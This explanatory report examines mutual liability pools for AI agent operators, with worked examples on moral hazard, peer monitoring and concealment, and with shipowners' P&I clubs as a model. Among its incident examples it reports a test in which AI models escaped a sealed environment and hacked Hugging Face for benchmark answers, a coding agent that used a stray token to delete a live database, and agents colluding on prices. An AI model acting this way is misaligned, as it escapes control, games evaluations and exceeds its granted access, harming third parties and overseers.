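# Mutual liability pools for AI agents and their operators as an incentive to monitor one another

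## What is a mutual liability pool, and what would one for AI agents cover?

A mutual liability pool is a group whose members agree to share the cost of damages that outsiders win against any one of them. Shipowners have run such pools since the nineteenth century, and researchers and insurers have recently suggested them for AI. Because each member pays when another fails, each may have a reason to check on the others. This is called peer monitoring, whether the members do it themselves or pay staff to do it.

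Suppose that twenty companies each use an AI agent to buy supplies. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as payments or code changes, with little human supervision. The companies are the agents' operators, which means they deploy the agents and are legally responsible for what the agents do. One agent causes a $10 million loss to outsiders. *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes one way this could happen. An agent told to buy as cheaply as possible could agree with other buyers' agents to cap what they all pay suppliers. (A real policy might well exclude price-fixing, but the arithmetic would be the same if the agent had leaked the suppliers' bank details.) Without a pool, that agent's operator owes the full $10 million. In a pool that splits losses equally, each of the twenty companies pays $500,000, including the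 nineteen whose agents did nothing wrong.

### How a mutual collects and pays

A mutual insurer is an insurance company that its policyholders own. If claims exceed the estimate, the policyholders bear the loss themselves, whereas a stock insurer's loss falls on the outside investors who own it. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer in response to devastating house fires, according to a Fortune (2025) article on a start-up that insures AI agents.

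Many liability mutuals raise money through calls, which are payments the mutual demands from members and can increase later if losses are worse than expected. Suppose the purchasing pool expects $2 million of claims this year and opens with a call of $100,000 on each member. The $10 million judgment is the year's only claim. The responsible member alone pays the first $1 million, called the retention, which leaves $9 million for the pool to cover. The pool already holds $2 million, so it calls for another $350,000 from every member to raise the remaining $7 million. In total, the company at fault pays $1.45 million and each of the others pays $450,000.

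The pool could limit what members owe by buying reinsurance, which is insurance against its own large losses. A contract that paid everything above $5 million would cut each member's share from $450,000 to $250,000, plus the cost of the contract. Many large mutuals can't call on members for extra money, and instead charge a fixed premium and rely on reserves. Pools that can make these calls matter most for monitoring, because one member's mistake visibly raises the other members' bills.

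### Three ways the incentives go wrong

Any insurance creates moral hazard, which means that the insured has less reason to be careful because someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose one operator pays an employee $50,000 a year to approve its agent's larger purchases, and dismissing the employee would raise the yearly chance of a $10 million loss by one percentage point. The added risk costs $100,000 a year on average, so an uninsured company that could pay such a loss would keep the employee. In the pool of twenty, with no retention, the company's share of that cost is only $5,000, so it would save money by dismissing the employee. With the $1 million retention, its share is still only $14,500. The retention is therefore not enough to deter the company, and the hope is that the other nineteen members would stop it.

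Adverse selection concerns who joins. If every member pays the same call, a company whose agent only reorders printer paper subsidises one whose agent trades industrial chemicals. The paper buyer therefore has a reason to leave. If it does, the average risk of the remaining members rises, and so does the next call. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, attributes both problems to a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what those models are used for, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist.

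Some companies are also judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe. A start-up with $200,000 in the bank loses the same $200,000 whether its agent does $1 million or $10 million of harm, so it has no financial reason to keep the harm to $1 million. If the harm reaches $10 million, the victims go without $9.8 million, which is called the residual liability. A pool can require its members to pay what another member owes but cannot pay, an arrangement known as joint liability. The victims then get their money, and the solvent members have a financial reason to monitor the start-up or keep it out of the pool.

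### Who answers for an AI agent today

An AI agent is the extreme case of a judgment-proof party. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Li draws on an essay by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because agents lack intentions, responsibility falls on the people or companies they act for. Even if an agent can send payments from a digital wallet, nobody can hold the agent itself responsible under existing US law, as PYMNTS noted in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

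So a company pays, and the operator is usually first in line. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. It is harder to say when the developer, which built the underlying AI model, or a software vendor in between should pay instead. In July 2024 a California court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, on the theory that both Workday and the employers using it could be directly liable. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Mark Rosanes, 2026) describes the dispute that insurers expect, in which the operator blames the developer's system and the developer replies that the operator misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access.

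Contracts settle much of this in the developers' favour. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer comparable terms. An operator that spends $60,000 a year on a model could therefore recover at most $60,000 of a $10 million loss. Developers promise to cover some intellectual property claims, but not injuries, discrimination or harmful autonomous actions. Legislation has not filled the gap in Europe. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although a revised directive on defective products now covers software.

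A cap of this kind binds only the customer who signed it, so outsiders can still sue the developer. A similar case arose in 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had been testing models with their safeguards switched off, using a hacking benchmark in a sealed environment. The models found a flaw in the barrier, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of the benchmark's answers. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so there was no second company to share the blame, but Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, still found no clear answer in the law. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that 700 agents took part, the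 payments site PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

### Which losses a pool would share

The Hugging Face break-in harmed an outsider, which is the sort of loss a liability pool is meant to cover. Many accidents with agents mainly harm the operator instead. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. A liability pool would not pay for PocketOS's own lost data, but it would pay if the rental businesses claimed damages for their disrupted bookings.

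Commercial insurers often sell the two kinds of cover together. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced a policy for companies that deploy agents, with cover available from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists triggers that include an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, or exposing data. The policy may then cover the operator's own costs, such as funds it cannot recover, as well as outsiders' claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage. The outsiders' claims matter more for a pool meant to encourage monitoring, because an operator already has good reason to protect its own database but less reason to protect someone else's.

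The more an agent can do, the more a pool would have to pay for. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Quanyan Zhu, 2026) separates information risk, which comes from what a system outputs or recommends, from action risk, which comes from what it does by itself. The same model may be a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a serious one when it runs a payment system. A pool that set its calls only by which model each member used would therefore miss much of the difference in risk between members. It would also need to know what each member had authorised its agents to do.

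### Agents, operators or developers as members

Proposals for AI pools differ over who should belong, and the case for monitoring changes with the answer.

Operators are the obvious members, as in the example of the twenty companies. They have assets to lose, and they control their agents' permissions and records. It is less clear that they could judge one another's systems, since only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. There are also a great many operators, and in a pool of a thousand, a $10 million loss would cost each member $10,000, which would not pay for much inspection.

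Developers are few and have the expertise to test one another's models. A pool of five would leave each with $2 million of the same loss, and developers' real losses could be far larger. They also have trouble buying enough insurance elsewhere. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, according to CSIS. However, developers are direct rivals with secrets to guard. Their losses may also be correlated, with one cause affecting many parties at once. Three developers account for over 80 percent of business use, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so a defect in one model could produce claims against thousands of operators together. The paper nonetheless suggests a dedicated mutual for developers as one way to cover catastrophes.

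The strangest of these options is a pool whose members are the agents themselves. Agents own nothing, so a backer would have to deposit a stake for each one, which would be forfeited if misconduct were proved. Agents might notice bad conduct by other agents faster than any human auditor, and they already meet in large numbers. Li reports that Moltbook, a forum where only agents may post, had more than 2.8 million of them by early March 2026. But the threat of losing a deposit works on a company because the company wants to keep its money, and an agent may not want to keep its deposit unless its training or instructions make it want to. Agents can also be poor checks on each other. Trout and colleagues cite a study in which two agents facing the same scam each recognised it as fake, then agreed with each other instead of verifying it independently.

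### Why pools are on the table now

Until recently few companies had to think about this, because their ordinary policies seemed to cover AI by default. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes the risk nor explicitly excludes it. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells insurance for agents and gains if buyers think their old policies are inadequate.) Silent cover is a weak basis for incentives, because an insurer that has not priced a risk cannot charge a careless customer more for it.

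Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Don Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed broader wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, and in July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

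Insurers may not use the exclusions they have had approved. AIG, for instance, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. Still, by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no product from state-licensed insurers to replace the lost cover, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Insurers have pulled back even though John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date", as reported by Manya Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. They seem to be reacting mostly to risks they cannot estimate.

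A small market in stand-alone policies has grown up in the gap they left. In February, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced what it called a first-of-its-kind policy for agents, based on AIUC's safety standard. AIUC now offers cover of up to $50 million per customer, and a competitor, Armilla, offers up to $25 million. Trout and colleagues consider such limits ten to a hundred times too small for the largest deployments, and the products expensive and often narrow. A pool could add capacity where commercial insurers are unwilling to, but its members would be staking their own money on a risk that professional insurers have declined to price.

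More money would not by itself make agents safer. An insurer could monitor them itself. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. A mutual pool would instead rely on the companies that run or build agents, on the assumption that they know better than an outside insurer where to look and will look once they have to pay for what they miss. The nineteen companies in the example might do that. They might also prefer paying $450,000 in a bad year to quarrelling with a trading partner, and pay the call without asking questions. The pool would then share losses without leading its members to monitor one another.

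## When does sharing losses give members a reason to watch one another?

The economics of shared losses grew out of studies of work teams, village borrowers and insurance customers. Sharing losses discourages members from taking care, but it can also lead them to check on one another. In most models from these studies, whether the checks make up for the lost care depends mainly on the group's size and on what its members can see and punish.

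Suppose a company's AI agent could cause a failure that costs outsiders $10 million. The company can take care, for instance by paying someone $30,000 a year to review the agent's permissions. Taking care lowers the yearly chance of a failure by two percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000 a year. Another member of the pool can monitor the company for $15,000 a year. Assume for now that monitoring always makes the company take care, and that one member's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

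### How care fades as the pool grows

On its own, the company would spend the $30,000 on care, because doing so saves it $200,000. In a pool of five that splits every loss equally, it bears only a fifth of the loss, so its care saves it $40,000, which is still enough to justify the spending. In a pool of twenty, its care saves it only $10,000, so it stops taking care. With these numbers, the company takes care only if the pool has six or fewer members.

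If all twenty companies reason this way, each saves $30,000 on care but pays an extra $200,000 in calls, because twenty careless members cause twenty times the extra losses of one and each pays a twentieth of the total. Every company ends up $170,000 a year worse off than if all had been careful, but none would gain by becoming careful alone.

Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987) restates it as the claim that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can induce every member to make the efficient effort. A member who slacks keeps the whole benefit of working less, while the whole team shares the resulting loss. To take full account of that loss, each member would have to bear all of it, and the members' shares would then add up to far more than the loss itself.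 In the pool of twenty, every company would have to pay $10 million after a failure, or $200 million in total. The victims' claim is only $10 million, so the other $190 million would have to go to someone outside the pool.

Holmström's solution was to bring in such an outsider. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* contrasts this with the view of Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who had argued in 1972 that firms exist to monitor the individuals in a team. In Holmström's model, shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because the team can agree to forfeit its output to them if the total falls short. A later paper, *Monitoring Teams*, notes a surprising implication. If members don't mind risk, someone designing their incentives can do as well by observing only the team's total performance as by observing each member's contribution.

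A mutual has no outside shareholders to fill this role, so it depends more on monitoring than an investor-owned firm does. It could appoint an outsider, but someone who collected $190 million whenever an agent failed would have a strong reason to want failures. Rasmusen raises the same concern about a manager who receives the team's forfeited output.

Holmström's theorem applies most directly when nobody can tell who caused a bad result. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) describes the standard set-up, in which members can't observe one another's effort and see only the team's total output. A liability pool usually has more information, because a claim names the company whose agent did the damage. The pool can charge that company extra, even if it can't tell whether the company was careless or unlucky. It would have more trouble deciding whom to charge if several members' purchasing agents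 had agreed to cap what they pay suppliers and nobody could establish which agent proposed it.

Rasmusen showed that the theorem need not hold when members dislike risk. After a bad result, the team draws lots. In one version, a single member pays and the rest benefit. In another, called the "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one member, who collects. If any contract that keeps the money within the team can prevent slacking, the massacre contract can, because it makes slacking the riskiest possible gamble.

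Liability pools probably can't use this lottery. A one-in-twenty chance of paying $10 million costs a member $500,000 on average, the same as an equal share, so the lottery changes the behaviour only of members who are averse to risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats firms as typically risk-neutral. Rasmusen's model also leaves out bad luck: the team draws lots only if somebody slacked, so nobody is penalised when every member is careful. Careful operators of AI agents will still have failures sometimes, and the lottery would then ruin some of them even though nobody had slacked.

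### Why nobody volunteers to check

When a company in the pool stops taking care, its peers pay for most of the resulting losses, so each could save money by getting the company to take care again. Each peer saves less as the pool grows, just as the company itself saves less by taking care.

| Members in the pool | What a company's care saves the company itself | Does it take care unprompted? | What its care saves any one peer | Would one peer pay $15,000 to monitor it? |
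|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40,000 | Yes | $40,000 | No need |
| 10 | $20,000 | No | $20,000 | Yes, if nobody else will |
| 20 | $10,000 | No | $10,000 | No |

Under equal sharing, a peer has a reason to monitor only in pools of seven to thirteen members. Monitoring is unnecessary in smaller pools, and in larger ones a single peer would lose money by doing it.

Even in the pool of ten, each of the nine peers would rather one of the other eight paid to watch. If they can't coordinate, a peer will spend $15,000 to gain $20,000 only when it sees at least a 75 percent chance that nobody else is already watching. Suppose each peer watches at random, just often enough to leave the others indifferent between watching and not (a mixed-strategy equilibrium). The company then goes unwatched about 72 percent of the time, even though a lone watcher would gain more than it spent.

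Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, gives two reasons why members of a large group have little incentive to monitor one another. Each member would prefer that others do the monitoring and bear the ill will that comes from reporting someone. Each member's share of a default is also so small that they would have little reason to monitor even if they couldn't leave the job to others. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reach a similar conclusion about work teams. When an employer sees only a team's joint output, small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones, and they found US survey data on workers consistent with this.

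Stiglitz's main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent small sums to groups of about five people who were responsible for one another's repayments. About 2 percent of its loans defaulted, compared with 60 to 70 percent at some other lenders. Stiglitz attributes much of Grameen's success to peer monitoring. But the comparison can't separate the effect of joint liability from the effects of everything else the bank did differently, so later researchers ran trials.

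The formal model in the same article has only two borrowers, so neither can leave the monitoring to a third. Each chooses between a safe project and a risky one, which pays more if it succeeds but fails more often. The bank bears much of the cost of failure and can't see which project a borrower picks, so it keeps the loan small enough that the safe project remains the borrower's better choice. The bank then offers each borrower a larger loan at a lower interest rate if the neighbour cosigns, agreeing to pay a set amount per dollar lent if the borrower defaults. Each neighbour now cares which project the other picks, so the bank can safely lend them more. Stiglitz proves that a small cosigning obligation leaves both better off, because the lower interest rate offsets the small added risk and the larger loan is a further gain.

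The proof assumes that obligations are small, but an AI pool might ask its members for hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also assumes that neighbours learn about each other for free by living close together, whereas companies that run AI agents would have to pay to find out what their peers' agents can do.

### A larger retention or a paid inspector

A pool of twenty can get companies to take care again without relying on volunteers, for example by raising the retention. With a retention of $2 million, a $10 million failure costs the company at fault $2.4 million, including its share of the rest. Lowering the chance of failure by two percentage points then saves the company $48,000 on average, which is more than the $30,000 it spends on care. With these numbers, any retention above about $1.05 million makes care worthwhile.

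The retention works without peer monitoring, and it slightly weakens the motive to monitor. The peers now share only $8 million of the loss, so one company's care is worth $8,000 a year to each peer instead of $10,000. The retention also leaves the company with some of the risk it joined the pool to get rid of.

A retention works only if the company bears it. If all twenty privately agree to reimburse one another's retentions, the company's saving from care falls from $48,000 back to $10,000. *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) proves that when people under an incentive scheme insure each other against outcomes the scheme's designer can also see, they always make the designer worse off. The designer could already have offered that insurance and had a reason not to. Insurance against troubles that only the members can see can help the designer. If members protect one another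 from a bad month unrelated to care, they bear less risk, and the designer can give them the same incentives more cheaply.

The other remedy is for the pool to hire an inspector and charge every member. Checking all twenty companies costs $300,000 a year, or $15,000 each. Each company also spends $30,000 on its own care, and its calls fall by $200,000, which leaves it $155,000 better off than in the careless pool. No single peer would pay $15,000 to have one company checked, because the check would save that peer only $10,000. When all twenty members share the fee, each pays $750 for the same saving. It matters that the pool collects the fee through the call, since a member that could opt out would still benefit without paying.

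A related model by the economist Fahad Khalil and co-authors supports this sort of coordination. In it, several parties, such as lenders to the same firm, have an interest in what one agent does. If they can't coordinate their monitoring or verify each other's, each relies on the others and they monitor very little. If they can, the model predicts that they will monitor too much, if anything. A shared inspector is a simple way to coordinate, but the members then have to make sure the inspector does the job.

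In this example, the retention gets the pool the same care as the inspector would, without the $300,000 cost of checks. The inspector is more useful when a company can't pay its retention or when nobody can tell whose agent caused the loss.

### A member that cannot pay

Suppose one company is judgment-proof, with only $1 million in assets to lose. Outside any pool, taking care would save it only $20,000 a year but cost $30,000, so it doesn't take care. A $2 million retention wouldn't change that, because the company couldn't pay it.

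Now suppose this company joins a pool in which the other members owe whatever it cannot pay. (Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed sharing this residual liability among AI developers.) After a $10 million failure, the company loses its $1 million and its peers pay the other $9 million. With four peers, each would owe $2.25 million, so the company's care is worth $45,000 a year to each, three times the cost of monitoring. With nineteen peers, each would owe about $474,000, and the company's care is worth about $9,500 a year to each, which is again too little to justify any of them monitoring it alone.

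Four peers could still leave the watching to one another, but the higher stakes make that less likely. If they too decide independently and at random whether to watch, the company goes unwatched about 23 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the solvent company in the pool of ten.

It makes a large difference which kind of company joins. A solvent company already takes care when it faces liability alone, so a pool can at best bring back the care that loss-sharing took away. A company that can't pay for the harm it does is careless to begin with, and monitoring by its peers can make it safer than it would have been uninsured. Trout's framework generalises this. Insurance can reduce harm on balance only if something was already keeping firms from taking enough care, and only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Besides a lack of assets, Trout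 lists competitive pressure, overconfidence and the expectation of a government bailout as reasons why a firm might be careless beforehand. (Trout's employer, AIUC, did not fund the research.)

The peers in the pool of five could also help the company rather than threaten it. Taking care costs the company only $10,000 a year more than it gains from doing so. If the others shared monitoring software that cut this cost from $30,000 to $18,000, the company would take care without being watched. Varian shows that lowering the cost of good conduct by a dollar helps the designer of an incentive scheme more than raising the cost of bad conduct by a dollar. Both make good conduct relatively more attractive, but only lowering its cost also makes a member more willing to stay.

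Members who must pay for a weak company's losses also have a reason to keep it out. Stiglitz expects borrowers who know one another to sort themselves by risk, with the safest forming one group, the next safest another, and the riskiest left with each other. The sorting could fail if a risky applicant can bribe members to admit it. Varian models a bank that interviews one randomly chosen member of each group and lends to everyone if that person is a good risk. A bad risk can then offer the others part of its loan in return for admission. The others refuse only if their own projects would return more than twice the money invested, since otherwise the bribe is worth more to them than the danger of losing their loans.

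Members can more easily refuse an applicant's bribe if the bank lends to them in turn and stops when one fails. In a group of four good borrowers, each then needs a return of only about 1.33 times the investment to turn the applicant away. In an AI pool, the bribe might be a discount or a large contract, and a member would refuse it only if its own cover was worth more than the bribe.

### Seeing and punishing

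So far, we have assumed that spending $15,000 on monitoring guarantees compliance. In practice, a peer that pays for monitoring has to learn something it didn't already know, and then make the other company worse off for having been careless.

Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz studied the first requirement in *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions* (1991). In their model, people with commercial insurance also help one another informally, which the insurer can't see. If friends and family know no more than the insurer about how careful someone is, their help displaces commercial cover and leaves people worse off. If they can observe each other's effort perfectly, the help is beneficial. AI operators would probably fall between these cases. A company that exchanges orders with another's purchasing agent every day may notice odd behaviour before an insurer does. But the company wouldn't normally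 see the agent's permissions or internal records, and an insurer could demand those as a condition of cover just as a pool could.

The success of mutual insurers isn't strong evidence that policyholders see more of one another's behavior, because mutuals have other advantages. The law professor Henry Hansmann argued in *The Organization of Insurance Companies* (1985) that early life insurance customers turned to mutuals partly to protect themselves from the insurer, since an investor-owned company could collect premiums for years and then gamble with the reserves. In *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, however, Smith and Stutzer (1995) use evidence from the industry's history to argue that mutuals arose as an efficient response to moral hazard combined with aggregate uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the whole group's losses. This fits AI liability well, since nobody can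 yet forecast the total losses. But a mutual can deal with uncertainty by adjusting what its policyholders pay after the fact, which doesn't require them to inspect one another.

In the pool of twenty, a solvent company saves $30,000 by being careless but can expect to pay $10,000 more in calls, so it gains $20,000. An inspector who always notices carelessness can deter it with a surcharge of just over $20,000. If the inspector notices only half the time, the surcharge has to exceed $40,000.

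A surcharge can also deter companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. The company with $1 million can't pay $10 million after a failure, but it can pay a $20,000 surcharge before one. Because it gains $10,000 a year from being careless, the surcharge would deter it as long as inspectors caught it more than half the time. Joint liability gives its peers a reason to impose the surcharge, and they can use the inspectors' findings as evidence.

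Expulsion is a stronger threat if membership is worth a lot. At the Grameen Bank, no member of a group could get new credit until the group had cleared its debts, and Stiglitz considers the denial of future credit an effective incentive. An operator that could buy equivalent cover elsewhere for the same price would lose nothing by being expelled. For now, the spread of AI exclusions makes other cover harder to find, which would make expulsion a stronger threat, but a pool that relied on this scarcity would lose its leverage over members once commercial insurers returned.

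The threat must also be credible. *Group Lending under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000) summarises a 1995 model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, in which group lending may reduce moral hazard compared with individual lending if borrowers face a strong enough threat of social penalties. Villagers can shun a neighbour who defaults, but companies have weaker social ties and may depend on one another for business. In the earlier example, each of the four peers gains $45,000 a year from making the weak company careful and spends $15,000 to do it, for a net gain of $30,000. A peer will keep quiet if complaining about the company would cost it more than that in lost orders.

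### When members hide failures instead

Members can avoid paying for a failure by hiding it as well as by preventing it. The bank in Stiglitz's model can't miss a default, because the repayment doesn't arrive. But the victims of a data leak may never learn where their information went, and suppliers may not realise that their customers' agents have agreed on a maximum price.

Let L be what a failure costs the pool if someone reports it. If the members conceal it, outsiders discover it with probability q, and the pool then pays L plus a penalty F. Concealment costs q(L + F) on average, so it is cheaper than reporting whenever q(L + F) is less than L. For a $10 million failure with a $10 million penalty, concealment is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. If that chance is only 10 percent, the penalty must exceed $90 million for reporting to be cheaper. With no penalty, concealment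 is cheaper unless discovery is certain.

Sharing losses gives more companies a motive to conceal failures. Without a pool, the other nineteen companies owe nothing when one company's agent fails, and any of them could report it at no cost. In the pool, a report costs each of them $500,000, so the companies best placed to notice the failure have a financial reason not to report it.

Sociologists and lawyers have studied this problem under the name of collective sanctions, which are penalties on a whole group for what one member did. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that such penalties can make sense even if most of the group is innocent, because its members are often better placed than an outsider to identify and control the wrongdoer. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn, in formal models published from 1988 onwards, showed that members of a threatened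 group may either police one another or unite against the authority that threatens them. Levinson's argument depends on members policing one another. The inequality suggests that members of a liability pool will tend to unite against the authority instead when failures are hard to detect and penalties are small.

A single company may also hide a failure from its own pool, for example by settling quietly with the victim or leaving a near miss out of its records. The retention that restores a company's reason to take care also gives it more reason to hide failures. Under equal sharing, reporting a $10 million failure costs the company at fault $500,000. With the $2 million retention, it costs $2.4 million, almost five times as much. A surcharge for every reported incident would also discourage reporting.

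Financial penalties do little to make the company with $1 million in assets more honest. It loses everything if it reports the failure, and it loses no more if it hides the failure and outsiders find out. It therefore gains by hiding the failure unless discovery is certain or it faces a non-financial penalty, such as a ban on operating agents or the prosecution of its managers.

Rewards for reporting can reverse these results. In the case of the $10 million failure with a $10 million penalty and a 25 percent chance of discovery, silence costs the pool $5 million on average, or $250,000 per member. A report costs each member $500,000, so all twenty prefer silence. If the first member to report a failure owes nothing towards it, that member saves the $250,000 that silence would have cost it on average, and the other nineteen pay about $526,000 each. Every member that knows about the failure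 then has a reason to report it, and to do so first.

In Stiglitz's model, two borrowers who have both taken the risky project can keep an agreement not to report each other, because if one reports, the other has time to report too, and neither gains. The exemption removes that protection because only the first report earns it. It should also work better in larger pools, where more companies might report, as long as enough of them know about the failure.

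A pool would willingly reward members for revealing what one company is hiding from the rest, but it has no such reason to reward reports that expose all its members to a claim. A court, a regulator or a reinsurer would probably have to require the exemption for those reports. The promise of an exemption must also be binding. Varian finds the same need for commitment in a model where skilled workers can teach unskilled ones. The employer must fix later pay terms in advance and keep to them, even after learning something that would make different terms more profitable. Otherwise, the skilled workers would keep their knowledge to themselves. If a pool promised not to penalise companies for reporting near misses and then raised their calls because of those reports, it would soon stop receiving them.

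## How do shipowners' mutual clubs control their members' risk?

Shipowners have shared one another's liability losses since 1855, so their clubs are a good place to see whether members of a pool really do watch one another. The industry calls them protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. A club pays when a member's ship injures a sailor, spoils a cargo, damages a dock or pollutes a coast. (Owners insure the ship itself separately.)

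The first club, Britannia, opened after new British laws let the families of people killed in accidents sue shipowners and let ports claim for damaged equipment. Müntzing's master's thesis, *Mutuality in P&I Insurance* (2009), explains that insurers at Lloyd's of London were unwilling to take on liabilities they couldn't assess. Twelve clubs now make up the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose *Sustainability report* puts their share of the world's fleet at 90 percent.

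### Who pays for a very large claim

Suppose a ship in one of these clubs causes $3.5 billion of damage during the 2026/27 insurance year. The shipowner first pays the deductible agreed with its club, and the club pays the rest of the first $10 million. All twelve clubs share the next $90 million through a common pool. Above $100 million, the clubs rely on reinsurance they buy together. Above $2.35 billion, they rely on a further contract called the collective overspill cover, which stops at $3.35 billion, according to the Group's renewal terms published by the UK P&I Club (2025). The clubs would have to collect the last $150 million from their shipowners through what they call an overspill call.

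The table compares this claim with the largest real one, from the container ship Dali. It leaves out the shipowner's deductible.

| Who pays | Part of the claim covered in 2026/27 | Share of a $3.5 billion claim | Share of the Dali claim at $2.8 billion, on 2024/25 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shipowner's own club | First $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| The pool of twelve clubs | $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | $90 million |
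| Joint reinsurance | $100 million to $2.35 billion | $2.25 billion | $2 billion |
| Collective overspill cover | $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | $1 billion | About $700 million |
| Levy on all shipowners | Above $3.35 billion | $150 million | Nothing so far |

The clubs keep somewhat more of the risk than the table shows, because they jointly own a reinsurer in Bermuda called Hydra. Hydra takes over the clubs' pool losses above $30 million, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *2025/26 Pool and GXL Reinsurance contract structure*. In 2026/27 it also pays the first $103.6 million of the year's losses in the lowest layer of joint reinsurance. If the $3.5 billion claim were the first of the year to reach that layer, the clubs would bear about $204 million of it, or just under 6 percent, before any levy. The levy is also limited. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze,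 2026), which proposes AI pools modelled on the clubs, puts the ultimate backstop at about $9 billion.

Nobody had ever claimed on the collective overspill cover before the Dali. On March 26, 2024, the ship lost power and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge's collapse killed six construction workers. In *DALI Allision with the Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2024), Britannia P&I assured members that the pool and the joint reinsurance backed the club. The market first reserved $1.5 billion for the loss, according to Howden Re's *The Baltimore Bridge settlement*. The owner and operator tried to limit their liability to $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship, under an 1851 American law. They agreed to pay the federal government $102 million, mostly for clearing the wreckage, according to Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse*. They then settled with the state of Maryland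 for $2.25 billion, according to MarineLink's *Historic Settlement Finalized for Dali Allision with Francis Scott Key Bridge*.

The total is now more than $2.8 billion, and Gallagher Specialty expects it to rise (*P&I Mid-Year Review 2026*, 2026). According to Rosanes's *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, one reinsurer at first declined to pay $180 million of the overspill cover, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed. About $300 million of that cover is left. If that runs out, the clubs would have to use their reserves or bill shipowners.

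Even the largest claim in the clubs' history therefore cost other shipowners little directly. The clubs' share, the first $100 million, was less than 4 percent of the claim, and Howden Re expects reinsurers to pay the vast majority. Smaller claims don't cost other shipowners much either. The UK P&I Club, one of the largest, covers its members' ships for a total of 168 million gross tons. If it split a $10 million claim by tonnage, the owner of a 100,000-ton ship would pay about $6,000. Watching the other ship would have been worth only about $6,000 to that owner, even if it were certain to prevent the accident.

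Big losses also raise the prices that shipowners pay later. For 2026/27 the Group raised the reinsurance charge for container ships by 15 percent, to $1.0237 per ton, and said that its changes reflected recent losses. The owner of a 100,000-ton container ship now pays about $102,000 a year for this layer of protection, some $13,000 more. The Group sets this charge by type of ship, so careful and careless container lines pay the same rate. A club that wants to reward care through its prices has to do so in the part that it sets itself.

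### What a club asks of a shipowner

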